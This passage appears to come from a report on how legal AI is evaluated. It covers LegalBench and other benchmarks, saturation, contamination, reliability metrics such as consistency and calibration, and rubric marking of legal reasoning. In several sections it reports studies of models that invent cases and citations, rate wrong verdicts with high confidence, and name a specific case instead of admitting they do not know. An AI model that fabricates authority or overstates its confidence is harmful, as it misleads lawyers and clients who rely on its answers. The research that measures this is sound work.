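A plain average also weights each ability by its number of tasks rather than its importance. Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 118 test interpretation, mainly because contracts and similar documents are plentiful. Only five test rule recall, the category that Guha and colleagues recommend for measuring how often models make up law. A model that failed every rule-recall item and got everything else right would still average about 97%.

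The detailed profile is less reliable where tasks are small, as many of them are. If a model gets 88 of 100 items right, the margin of error from the choice of items alone is roughly six points either way. On LegalBench's items about hearsay, the American rule that limits second-hand statements as evidence, GPT-4 was right on 97% of the standard cases but only 45% of the cases in which a party used the statement for some purpose other than proving it true. The second group had 20 items, so each was worth five points. The average over a whole suite is steadier, but it hides the differences that a user needs to know about.

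The theory behind a suite can be wrong too. Li and colleagues describe memorisation as the foundation for more advanced abilities. But GPT-4 scored between 14% and 35% on the memorisation tasks and 80% on naming the charge or cause of action, which they class as logical inference. This is probably because the naming task supplies the facts and the possible answers, so the model can answer without recalling much law. Li and colleagues say that their levels are not a fixed order of learning and that one task may draw on several of them. The level names therefore describe the tasks only roughly, and a high score for "logical inference" is weaker evidence of that ability than the name suggests.

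No suite of this kind shows whether a model can combine its abilities. Suppose a model recalls the right rule in 80% of cases and, when given the rule, reaches the right conclusion in 80%. It can do both in 80% of cases if it fails on the same ones each time, but in only 60% if it fails on different ones. We can't tell which is true from the two scores, because the recall items and the conclusion items concern different cases. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that each of their tasks tests a single type of reasoning, while a law student has to build each step of an exam answer on the one before.

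### Saturation

Vals AI, a company that tests language models and publishes the results, still runs LegalBench on new models. On its *LegalBench* board of 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Of the 151 models listed, 53, including the leader, are within five points of the top score. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 is only about six points behind the leader.

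LegalBench is close to saturation, the point at which better models no longer get noticeably better scores. Some later models do worse than earlier ones from the same developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.57%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.30%. The test also separates strong models poorly. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 are 0.3 points apart on it, but nine points apart on the German exam opinions.

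Even on a saturated benchmark, a score near 90% means that a model does most of these short tasks correctly. The test can also still identify weak models. OpenAI's small GPT 5 Nano scored 50%, about what random guessing would get on a yes-or-no question, which is the format of 112 LegalBench tasks. But the ranking near the top is almost no help to a law firm choosing between leading models.

The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. Vals AI gives the example of a question about where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One answer named Rule 5, which covers later filings, as the main source and added that Rule 4 covers serving a summons. It was marked incorrect, although Vals AI says that both rules deal with notice and that the question only implies it is about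 the first notice of a suit. If some of the remaining errors are disagreements of this kind, a model could get better at legal work without scoring higher.

Vals AI's *CaseLaw* shows that a benchmark can saturate well below 90%. This private test asks models questions about recent Canadian court decisions, which they must answer from the documents provided. Scores on the first version reached almost 90%, so Vals AI wrote a harder one. By 4 May 2026 the best score on the new version was 79.31%, from xAI's Grok 4.3, and Vals AI retired the test as saturated. The top scores were still spread out, with Grok 4.3 almost six points ahead of the next model, but they no longer tracked general progress. GPT 4.1, an older OpenAI model, was third with 69.88%, ahead of OpenAI's later GPT 5.5 with 66.24%.

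Those results have at least two possible explanations. Newer models may not have become better at reading Canadian judgments, or the remaining questions may have had doubtful answers or marking. Vals AI used a model judge for this test, and from November 2025 the judge was GPT 5.1, which also ranked second on the test. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, so the 79% is hard to use as a measure of what models still lack.

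### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, often with their answers, were in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it can overstate how well the model would handle a lawyer's next case, which will not be in the training data. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a suite's items unaided but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. Its score will be 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 80 = 86%. On LegalBench, those six extra points would close the gap between the model in 53rd place and the leader. Developers also train on different data, so contamination can change the order of the models as well as raise their scores.

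Suites are especially exposed to training-data leakage because their makers reuse older tests. Guha and colleagues list 101 of LegalBench's 162 tasks as coming from datasets that other researchers had already published online, and another 29 as original but already online. The other 32 first appeared online when the benchmark was published in August 2023. They warned that some tasks might have leaked into the training data of the commercial models, but did not measure how many.

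Li and colleagues tried to keep datasets that developers had used heavily out of LexEval, but it includes JEC-QA and CAIL2018, two public datasets that some developers have already used for training. Hu and colleagues therefore list contamination among LexEval's weaknesses. This still matters because papers on new Chinese legal models, such as *PoliLegalLM* (2026), continue to use LexEval as a benchmark.

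High scores on a public suite may therefore mean that models have mastered the skills it tests, that they have seen the items, or both. The best check is a comparable test that the models cannot have seen. If a model does much worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, memorization probably explains part of its original score. To prevent models from having seen the questions in CaseLaw, Vals AI kept them private and chose decisions later than the models' training data. That test became saturated anyway, so unseen questions guard against memorization but do not prevent saturation.

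Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote new questions for the same purpose in *LexGenius*. They started from recent exam questions and judgments, used a language model to adapt or draft many of the items, and had nine master's students in law review them. The 8,385 multiple-choice questions cover seven dimensions, including legal ethics and judicial practice, and twenty narrower abilities. Six legal professionals averaged about 88%, and the best of twelve models, DeepSeek-R1, scored about 65%.

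The difference was largest in applying the law, where the professionals scored 89% and DeepSeek-R1 46%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier and several are very small, so these figures do not show how large the gap is today. The lower scores also do not prove that older suites were contaminated, because the new questions may be harder. Liu and colleagues have put their questions online, so developers can train future models on them.

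## What reliability means and how it differs from accuracy

The scores described so far measure how often a model answers test items correctly. A lawyer who wants to rely on the model also needs to know, for example, whether it would give the same answer tomorrow and whether it gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong. People usually call this reliability, but they rarely define it precisely.

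Hu and colleagues use "reliability" in two ways. They list "reasoning reliability" among the main difficulties in testing legal models, where it means that the steps of an argument are sound. They also list "fairness and reliability" under trustworthiness, a separate dimension in their scheme. They define neither use, so a test maker cannot tell from the survey what to measure.

### Definitions from engineering

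Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a search engine or a booking system) because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what conditions the agents will work in or what users will ask of them.

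Suppose a chatbot had correctly told Sadnan Khan that he could not claim unfair dismissal, but had invented the reason. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would call that a failure because they treat sound reasoning as part of the task. If the chatbot had detected a gap in its reasoning and sent Khan to a lawyer, they would call that a success. They add that evidence of reliability covers only the exact system tested, so when a vendor changes the model, the instructions or the legal database, the affected parts need testing again.

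Rabanser and colleagues measure only behaviour that an outsider can observe, and none of their metrics checks whether the reasoning is sound. This makes reliability easier to measure, but a model that gives the same bad argument every time can score well.

### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and derived four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics in total.

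Consistency means the system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. If an adviser uploads a tenant's lease twice and asks whether the tenant may leave in June, the answer should not change. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions the system takes, their order, and the time and money it uses. A research tool that looks up the current statute on Monday and skips that step on Tuesday may give the right answer both times, but a law firm cannot learn how it works from one audit.

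Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. To measure it, the researchers reword the request, make a tool fail or change the format of the data, and then divide the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when a solicitor words them and 60% when a client does, its robustness score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. They leave out deliberate attacks, such as feeding a model false law.

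Predictability means that the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Suppose a tool answers ten questions about dismissal and gets seven right. If it states 70% confidence every time, its confidence matches its success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer cannot tell which three answers to check. If it states 95% for the seven right answers and 30% for the three wrong ones, the lawyer can. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It takes the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages the squares. Rabanser and colleagues subtract that average from 1, so higher is better. The tool scores 0.79 with uniform confidence and 0.97 with varied confidence.

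The researchers define safety narrowly, to mean that failures do limited harm. A drafting tool that misnumbers a paragraph wastes a minute of someone's time, while one that sends a client's medical history to the other side does irreversible damage. To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the system breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, and subtract the result from 1. They report this score separately from their overall average.

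Hu and colleagues also include robustness and safety in their trustworthiness dimension. Consistency over repeated runs has no clear place in their scheme. They say that models advising the public should recognise and communicate their limits, which is close to predictability, but they describe no benchmark for this.

### Two models with the same accuracy

To measure how consistent a model's results are, the tester runs each task several times and calls the share of successes p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

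Suppose Model A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Every task scores 1, so its consistency is 1. Model B solves each task 80% of the time, so every task scores (1.6 − 1)² and its consistency is 0.36. The table's other figures assume that a user picks a task at random and tries it three times, and that Model B's tries are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
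| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of three successes in three tries | 0.80 | 0.512 |
| Chance of at least two successes | 0.80 | 0.896 |
| Chance of at least one success | 0.80 | 0.992 |

A lawyer would prefer Model A for routine work that a firm can sort into types. If the model reads rent clauses correctly but always misreads break clauses, the firm can find this out once, give the break clauses to a person and leave the rest to it.

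Model B is better when the lawyer can ask several times and check the answers easily. Someone searching for a precedent can read each suggested case and needs only one good one. Taking the majority of three answers also raises Model B's accuracy to about 90% but leaves Model A's unchanged. Repeating the question also helps a member of the public who cannot check the answer, because Model B's answers may conflict and so warn of a mistake. Model A would probably repeat the same mistake.

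A model that fails every task also scores 1, so high consistency is not always good. The formula uses only success and failure, so a model that fails by inventing a different case each time still counts as perfectly consistent. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, Model B would succeed every time on about a third of the tasks by luck, and its expected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

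Rabanser and colleagues' consistency metric is not quite independent of accuracy, although they describe their metrics that way. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 95% accuracy it cannot fall below 0.81. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### Results for 15 models

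Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, neither of which covers legal work. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each request and made about a fifth of the tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

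Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency from run to run stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when somebody reworded the request.

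Recent models were clearly better calibrated. Their ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. So a newer model might estimate its average success rate well and still not show a user which answers to check.

The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and on a set of 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers also connected the models to tools in only one way per benchmark. The results still show that accuracy can rise without a similar rise in reliability, but they do not directly measure how models behave on legal questions.

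### Repeating a legal question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeatedly asked models the same legal questions. The questions came from 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. A language model turned each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The model under test then had to say which side should win.

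The researchers asked three models each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if any of the 20 answers differed.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 50.4 | 46.4 |

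Claude-3.5 was by far the most stable model but was no more accurate than GPT-4o, measured by how often each agreed with the courts. OpenAI's o1, which the researchers could not set to temperature zero, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

The percentages sound worse than they are, because one differing answer in 20 is enough to make a question count as unstable, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini-1.5's unstable questions varied by about that much. A 14–6 split is more serious. If the party that won in court is treated as the correct answer, a question with that split scores only 0.16 on Rabanser and colleagues' formula, whichever side got the 14.

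These were also hard questions, on which the judges disagreed. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. A client who asks once sees only one of the answers, and nothing in it shows that the next run might favour the other side. That is so even if a model should waver on such questions, as one could argue. *Judge AI* (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal many times, at a temperature deliberately chosen to let its rulings vary as real judges' rulings do.

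The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Its questions were also so close that we can learn little from it about how often models change their answers on settled law.

### Rewording the question

Rewording had a stronger effect in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of ordinary meaning. Courts often read a word in a statute or contract as ordinary speakers would, for example when deciding whether a golf cart is a "vehicle" under an insurance policy. The study tested 15 models on 138 such scenarios, each worded nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario, the model gave both possible answers across the nine wordings.

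If each answer were a coin toss, all nine would agree in one case out of 256, or about eight of the 2,070, so the result is about what chance would produce. But the models may not have been guessing. Some wordings reversed the order of the options or added a negative, and a model that tends to pick the first option or agree with the question would change its answer in nearly every scenario for that reason alone. Either way, if a judge asks such a model about a disputed word, the answer may depend more on how the question is phrased than on what the word means.

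### Stated confidence

Lawyers could accept some wrong answers if the model marked the doubtful ones. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of models inventing law, found that they did not always predict their own errors. More recent tests suggest that the problem remains.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 Indian contract-law problems to three consumer products and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a rating of 9 or 10 on four problems (6.7%), Perplexity on nine (15.0%) and Meta AI on 19 (31.7%). The products did worst on ten problems about specific performance (an order to carry out a contract), where a 2018 amendment had changed the law. They were between 50% and 70% accurate on those problems.

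The researchers divided by all 60 problems rather than by the number of wrong answers, so a product that makes fewer mistakes gets a better figure even if it is just as overconfident when it is wrong. They also told the products to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues accept that this may have raised the ratings. Some of the law was unsettled, which a good adviser would have pointed out.

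A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests this with CaseHOLD, a benchmark in which the model reads a passage from a US judgment and picks, from five options, the legal point for which the judge cited a case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct point with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items. Six generative language models still picked a wrong point in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items.

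Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Two of them had nearly the same accuracy but made different mistakes.

| | pplx-decider | d1-ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items (%) | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Picked a wrong point when none was right (%) | 56.5 | 41.0 |
| Chose "none" when a right point was there (%) | 1.8 | 9.5 |

A lawyer who fears a false citation in a court filing should prefer d1-ultra, since an unnecessary "none" only means spending time looking up the case. Accuracy counts a false citation and an unnecessary "none" as equal errors. Demir found that a second model can warn of wrong answers when the first doesn't. When the test accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person even though a correct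 point was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Demir ran small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest models. In a separate test on statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o detected in 72% of cases that it lacked a needed provision, and Qwen3-32B did so in 54%.

### Whether the test itself is reliable

Psychologists call a test reliable if giving it again produces about the same score. A test can be reliable in this sense even when the model taking it is unreliable. Model B answers any given question differently from one run to the next, but on a benchmark of 1,000 questions these differences mostly cancel out, and its total score typically changes by only about 1.3 points between runs.

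*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports the results of running multiple-choice benchmarks ten times. Total scores were very similar across runs, but models with almost the same total differed greatly in how consistently they answered individual questions. Inconsistency was mostly a problem of very small models, which seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues' finding. However, the tasks were different, and a multiple-choice question leaves less room for variation than a long task with many steps.

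*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating runs, even at temperature zero, and rewording the test questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results support the advice on repeated runs.

Tests with a model judge have a further source of error, because the judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a model judge repeat the same comparison of two models, and 21.2% of the results on individual prompts came out differently. The two models were closely matched, so the figure would probably be lower for an unequal pair. The inconsistency still matters for a law firm that uses a model judge to decide which of two contract summaries to send out, because the firm depends on single verdicts and not on an average.

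Low reliability limits how well a test can predict other outcomes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard rule from psychology that a test's correlation with a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If scores from two rounds of a legal test correlate at only 0.40, they cannot correlate with the quality of a lawyer's finished work at more than about 0.63.

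### Whether the test measures the right thing

Reliable scores may still measure the wrong thing. A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of evidence of validity, including whether the test resembles real use and whether its scores predict later performance. LexEval's privacy questions, for example, test only knowledge of privacy law, so a model could get the same high score on every run and still give away a client's secrets.

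Agreement between markers has the same limit. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 exam answers and gave the same material to 26 model judges. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The examiners reached 0.36, and a panel of three leading model judges reached 0.77. A test maker would choose the model judges on those figures alone.

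Nearly all the human disagreement was about how to mark answers that reached the right result without naming the decisive section of the code, which the marking rules did not cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. On the other ten answers, the examiners and the three model judges agreed equally well. Of the 26 model judges, 22 marked the disputed answers much as the two lenient examiners did, and none consistently marked like the strict one. The model judges' high agreement doesn't prove the strict examiner wrong, since in practice a lawyer who leaves out the decisive section has given the court no legal basis for the result.

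An invalid test can also distort measurements of a system's reliability. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong reference answers. A model that solved such a task correctly and stated high confidence was marked wrong, so it looked overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose and nearly all of the models' predictability scores improved, although the models had not changed.

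## Correct answers and sound legal reasoning

Hu and colleagues treat output accuracy and legal reasoning as separate dimensions. In law, a right result can occur without a sound argument and vice versa, so a tester cannot assess the arguments by marking only the results.

### Right results on bad grounds, and good arguments that lose

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three language models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of an appeal and draft the judgment. The official examining committee found the outcome largely correct in the ruling drafted by Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. But the draft cited articles that do not exist and misread Article 107(3) of the Public Procurement Law, which covers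 adding missing documents to a bid. The committee gave it 0 of the 30 points for legal provisions and 30 out of 100 overall.

The grounds for a correct answer matter for the next case, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to know who won. If a chatbot correctly told Sadnan Khan that he could not claim, but invented the reason that supermarkets are exempt, it would also reject a good claim from a supermarket worker with five years' service.

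*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, from Korea, in which the beneficiary of an insurance policy sued after the insured person died. The policy covered accidents, which had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would count as external, but death from an existing medical condition would not. The insured person had previously fainted several times after drinking, and the court dismissed the claim. OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the person had choked.

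So o3 applied the right test and had evidence for its view, and the beneficiary's own lawyer could have argued the same thing. Lee and colleagues still class the answer as a reasoning error, because the court drew a different inference from the evidence. That is fair if the evidence against o3's view was clearly stronger. But a marker who uses the judgment as the answer key cannot tell a bad argument from a good one that the judge rejected.

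### What "correct" means when lawyers disagree

Most legal benchmarks treat the court's decision as the correct answer, a convenient choice because courts publish their decisions. This approach works less well when another judge might have decided differently. In the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, for example, models gave opposite answers with sound analysis for each.

One way to deal with this is to leave out cases that depend on a judge's discretion, as Lee and colleagues do. They use no criminal cases, because a Korean judge can choose a sentence within a range, and they drop civil judgments that contain phrases such as "compensation for damages" or "liability rate". This makes the answer key less open to dispute, but it also removes a question many clients care about, which is how much money they will get. Disagreement about evidence also remains, as the insurance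 case shows.

The Polish committee gives few marks for the ruling itself. Most go to the argument, which is graded on the construction of the judgment, the legal provisions, the analysis of the facts and the logic. That suits an exam for future adjudicators, but a client with a deadline would probably give the ruling more weight.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study of legal research tools from October 2025, used reference answers from law firms but let the markers depart from them. Vals AI accepts that there is not always a fully correct answer to write in advance, especially when many sources could support the same point.

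When the law is unsettled, perhaps the best way to grade legal advice is to count the uncertainty as part of the correct answer. A good adviser says so, explains both positions and estimates which is stronger, and lawyers can write that into a rubric. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts agree on standards for recurring situations before they wrote any criteria, and one of those standards covers answers under uncertainty. This approach is less useful for testing a model that drafts judgments, since a court has to decide one way or the other.

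### Invented and misused citations

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, distinguish several possibilities when a model cites a case that is not in the answer key. The case may not exist, it may exist but with a different volume or page number, it may be real but unrelated to the question, or it may be relevant but missing from the key.

An invented case could count against a model on any of Hu and colleagues' three dimensions. It lowers accuracy because it is false, and the reasoning fails at the step that relies on it because that step has no support. It also lowers trustworthiness, because it has misled someone who may be unable to check it, and a lawyer who files it can be fined, as Stephen Aarons was for invented witnesses. A tester who counts it under all three penalizes one error three times, but if the tester counts it under only one, a reader of the other two scores will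 not know about it.

Lee and colleagues did not score citations. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers cited for a single rule about debtors who give away property to avoid paying. Each judgment cites only one or two of them, so grading against the judgment would penalise other correct citations. Checking properly would mean looking up each cited case, but most Korean judgments are not freely available.

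An answer can also be correct but lack citations. In an example from Chen, Li and colleagues, a model has to rank three claims on one car. It correctly puts the repairer's lien first, the registered mortgage second and the later pledge third. It earns 26 points for this, but none on three further criteria that require the article numbers of the Civil Code. The car's owner needs only the ranking, but a lawyer writing to a court would also need the articles.

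To test models without a search tool, Chen, Yin and Zhou made 23,646 questions of five kinds from 1,000 US court opinions issued in the past decade. In the first kind, the model receives a lawyer's request and must name the cases that the court cited in the original opinion. One request, for example, asks which cases would help a passenger charged by New Jersey after police searched a car without a warrant. The second kind also gives the model a few of the citations. None of the 21 models had an F1 score above 7 out of 100 on either task.

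The models rarely responded that they did not know the answer. Chen, Yin and Zhou define a misleading answer rate, the share of low-scoring answers (40 or below) that still name a specific case. This rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

But a model can score low without inventing any cases. Suppose the court cited 14 cases, and a model names five real and relevant ones, only one of which the court cited. Its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/14 and its score is about 10.5 out of 100. The answer would count as misleading even though a lawyer could use all five cases. Chen, Yin and Zhou had reviewers sort a sample of the unlisted citations into the kinds described above, but only as a qualitative check that did not affect the scores. The misleading answer rate is therefore an upper limit on how often these failures involve invented law.

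Chen, Yin and Zhou also conclude that models find it easier to check a citation than to produce one. Their marking scheme weakens this conclusion. In one checking task, the model reads a paragraph and says whether the citation in it contains an error. A right answer earns 5 points, but a model gets 2 points for reporting an error that is not there, or for spotting a real one without correcting it. A model that reported an error every time and never corrected one would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

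The same thing happens when the model has to identify a case from an anonymous description. Naming the wrong case earns 2 points out of 5, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. Scores are much higher, from 67 to 96, when the model must say whether a named case supports a legal point. But in the published example, the question opens by naming the right case and then asks about a different one, so a careful reader could answer it without knowing any law.

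Chen, Yin and Zhou then told three small models not to guess. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. Correct citations stayed near zero for all three. An instruction can therefore make some models less likely to mislead people without making them more accurate, which is a good reason to record misleading answers and accuracy separately.

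### Research tools and a lawyer baseline

Commercial research tools search a legal database before they answer, which should reduce invented citations. Magesh and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. According to Karp and colleagues, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases and varied widely in accuracy and in how readily they answered. That was strong evidence against advertising such products as "hallucination-free". The results are now mainly of historical interest because vendors have changed the models behind their products.

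Vals AI tested four different products, three from specialist legal companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. Six large law firms and other contributors supplied 200 questions about US law with model answers and sources. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

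They marked three things:

| Criterion | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | A correct answer without errors of law or fact |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | The sources in the reference answer, all real and still good law |
| Appropriateness | 10% | A clear answer, ready to send to a colleague or client |

The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal products between 78% and 81%, but the legal products were about six points ahead of ChatGPT on authoritativeness. This suggests that a specialist database improves the sources much more than the answer itself.

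The single weighted score is less useful. A correct, well-written answer without any sources scores 50 + 0 + 10 = 60%. An equally well-written but wrong answer that lists all the right sources scores 0 + 40 + 10 = 50%. To a client, the difference between them would be much larger than ten points. The marking guide also has no separate criterion for reasoning. A bad argument loses marks under accuracy only if it contains a misinterpretation, a factual error or an omission.

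The lawyers' score does not show that they knew less law. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave a short answer that left out the exceptions, and scored 18%. The products wrote longer answers and scored between 80% and 100%. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers generally lost marks for brevity, since the markers compared each answer with a full reference. The lawyers scored 100% on another question, about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California, because they recognised that it concerned securities. Some of the products answered it as a real estate question.

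Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the products outscored the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and trailed by an average of nine points on the questions where the lawyers did better. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but the published averages put them only five to nine points ahead. Perhaps Vals AI calculated the margins from the best product on each question.

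Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a customer of Vals AI. The three tools that Magesh and colleagues tested did not take part, so the two studies cannot show whether those products have improved.

Hu and colleagues were too sweeping when they wrote in January 2026 that nobody had systematically evaluated hallucination in legal models. *Large Legal Fictions* had measured it in 2024, Magesh and colleagues had run a preregistered study, and Vals AI had marked the sources of several hundred answers. Chen, Yin and Zhou made a narrower claim in May 2026 that is easier to defend. They wrote that finding and verifying exact case citations had still not been systematically evaluated for reliability and safety. Their own benchmark covers only US law and only models without search.

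### How rubrics mark a legal argument

Two standard forms of legal argument are IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), which LegalBench partly follows, and the syllogism, in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the conclusion follows from both. In Khan's case, the major premise is that a worker needs six months' employment by the day of notice to claim, the minor premise is that he was three days short, and the conclusion is that he cannot claim.

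The form of a legal syllogism is easy to imitate. Khan's AI-written filings could have stated a rule, a date and a conclusion in the right order and still been wrong, because they used the wrong date. A marker who looks only for the parts of a syllogism would miss the error. The difficult step is deciding whether particular facts fall under the words of the rule.

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives that step more weight than the others. Its 850 questions about Chinese law come from real judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases. Sixty are consultations in which the client leaves out or hides important facts, and the model earns marks for asking about them. In 750 the model must analyse a case, and in 40 it must draft a document for a client whose account is muddled. Thirty-nine legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers, spending an average of three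 hours on each, and the rubrics contain about 12,500 criteria.

One of the case analyses concerns a couple who divorced on paper to keep a public rental flat and qualify to buy another home. They went on living together and later disagreed about a lottery prize. The correct conclusion is that each owns half of the prize, and that a payment of 250,000 yuan for the home does not count against either share. One model reached this conclusion, but it treated a disputed receipt as a matter of fraud under Article 148 of the Civil Code without considering whether there had been a serious misunderstanding. It also failed to cite Article 303, on dividing jointly owned property.

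A model judge without a rubric gave this answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the marks were as follows.

| Part of the answer | Marks | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| Facts | 10 | 20 |
| Reasoning | 24 | 30 |
| Statutes | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 80 |

A test of output accuracy would have given the answer full marks. The rubric shows a developer where the answer is weak, and a lawyer who saw the marks lost on the statutes would have reason not to copy it into a court document.

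In simple cases, the judge checks the answer against a list of points. In complicated cases, it follows a series of intermediate questions and gives marks for reasoning only if the model takes the steps in the right order. Leading models lost six to eight points for reasoning in the complicated cases.

Shi and colleagues tested 24 models. These are the percentages of the available marks that four of them earned on the case analyses.

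| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.0 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 86.2 | 60.3 | 34.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.3 | 89.9 | 53.4 | 21.6 |

Grok 4.1 Fast is only 6.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on conclusions but 32 points behind on statutes, so the two would look fairly close if judged on conclusions alone.

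However, the published scores give a correlation of 0.92 between conclusions and reasoning across all 24 models, by calculation. A test of conclusions would therefore rank the models much as a test of reasoning does. The correlation is probably higher than it would be for closely matched models with separate markers, because these models range from small ones to some of the strongest of 2025 and the same judge marked both parts of each answer. It also does not identify which individual answers rest on bad grounds.

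The Polish exam suggests that the link between correct answers and sound reasoning is weaker when accuracy is measured with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of those questions correctly and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 70%. But the committee gave GPT-4.1's written judgment 37 points out of 100 and Bielik's 8.

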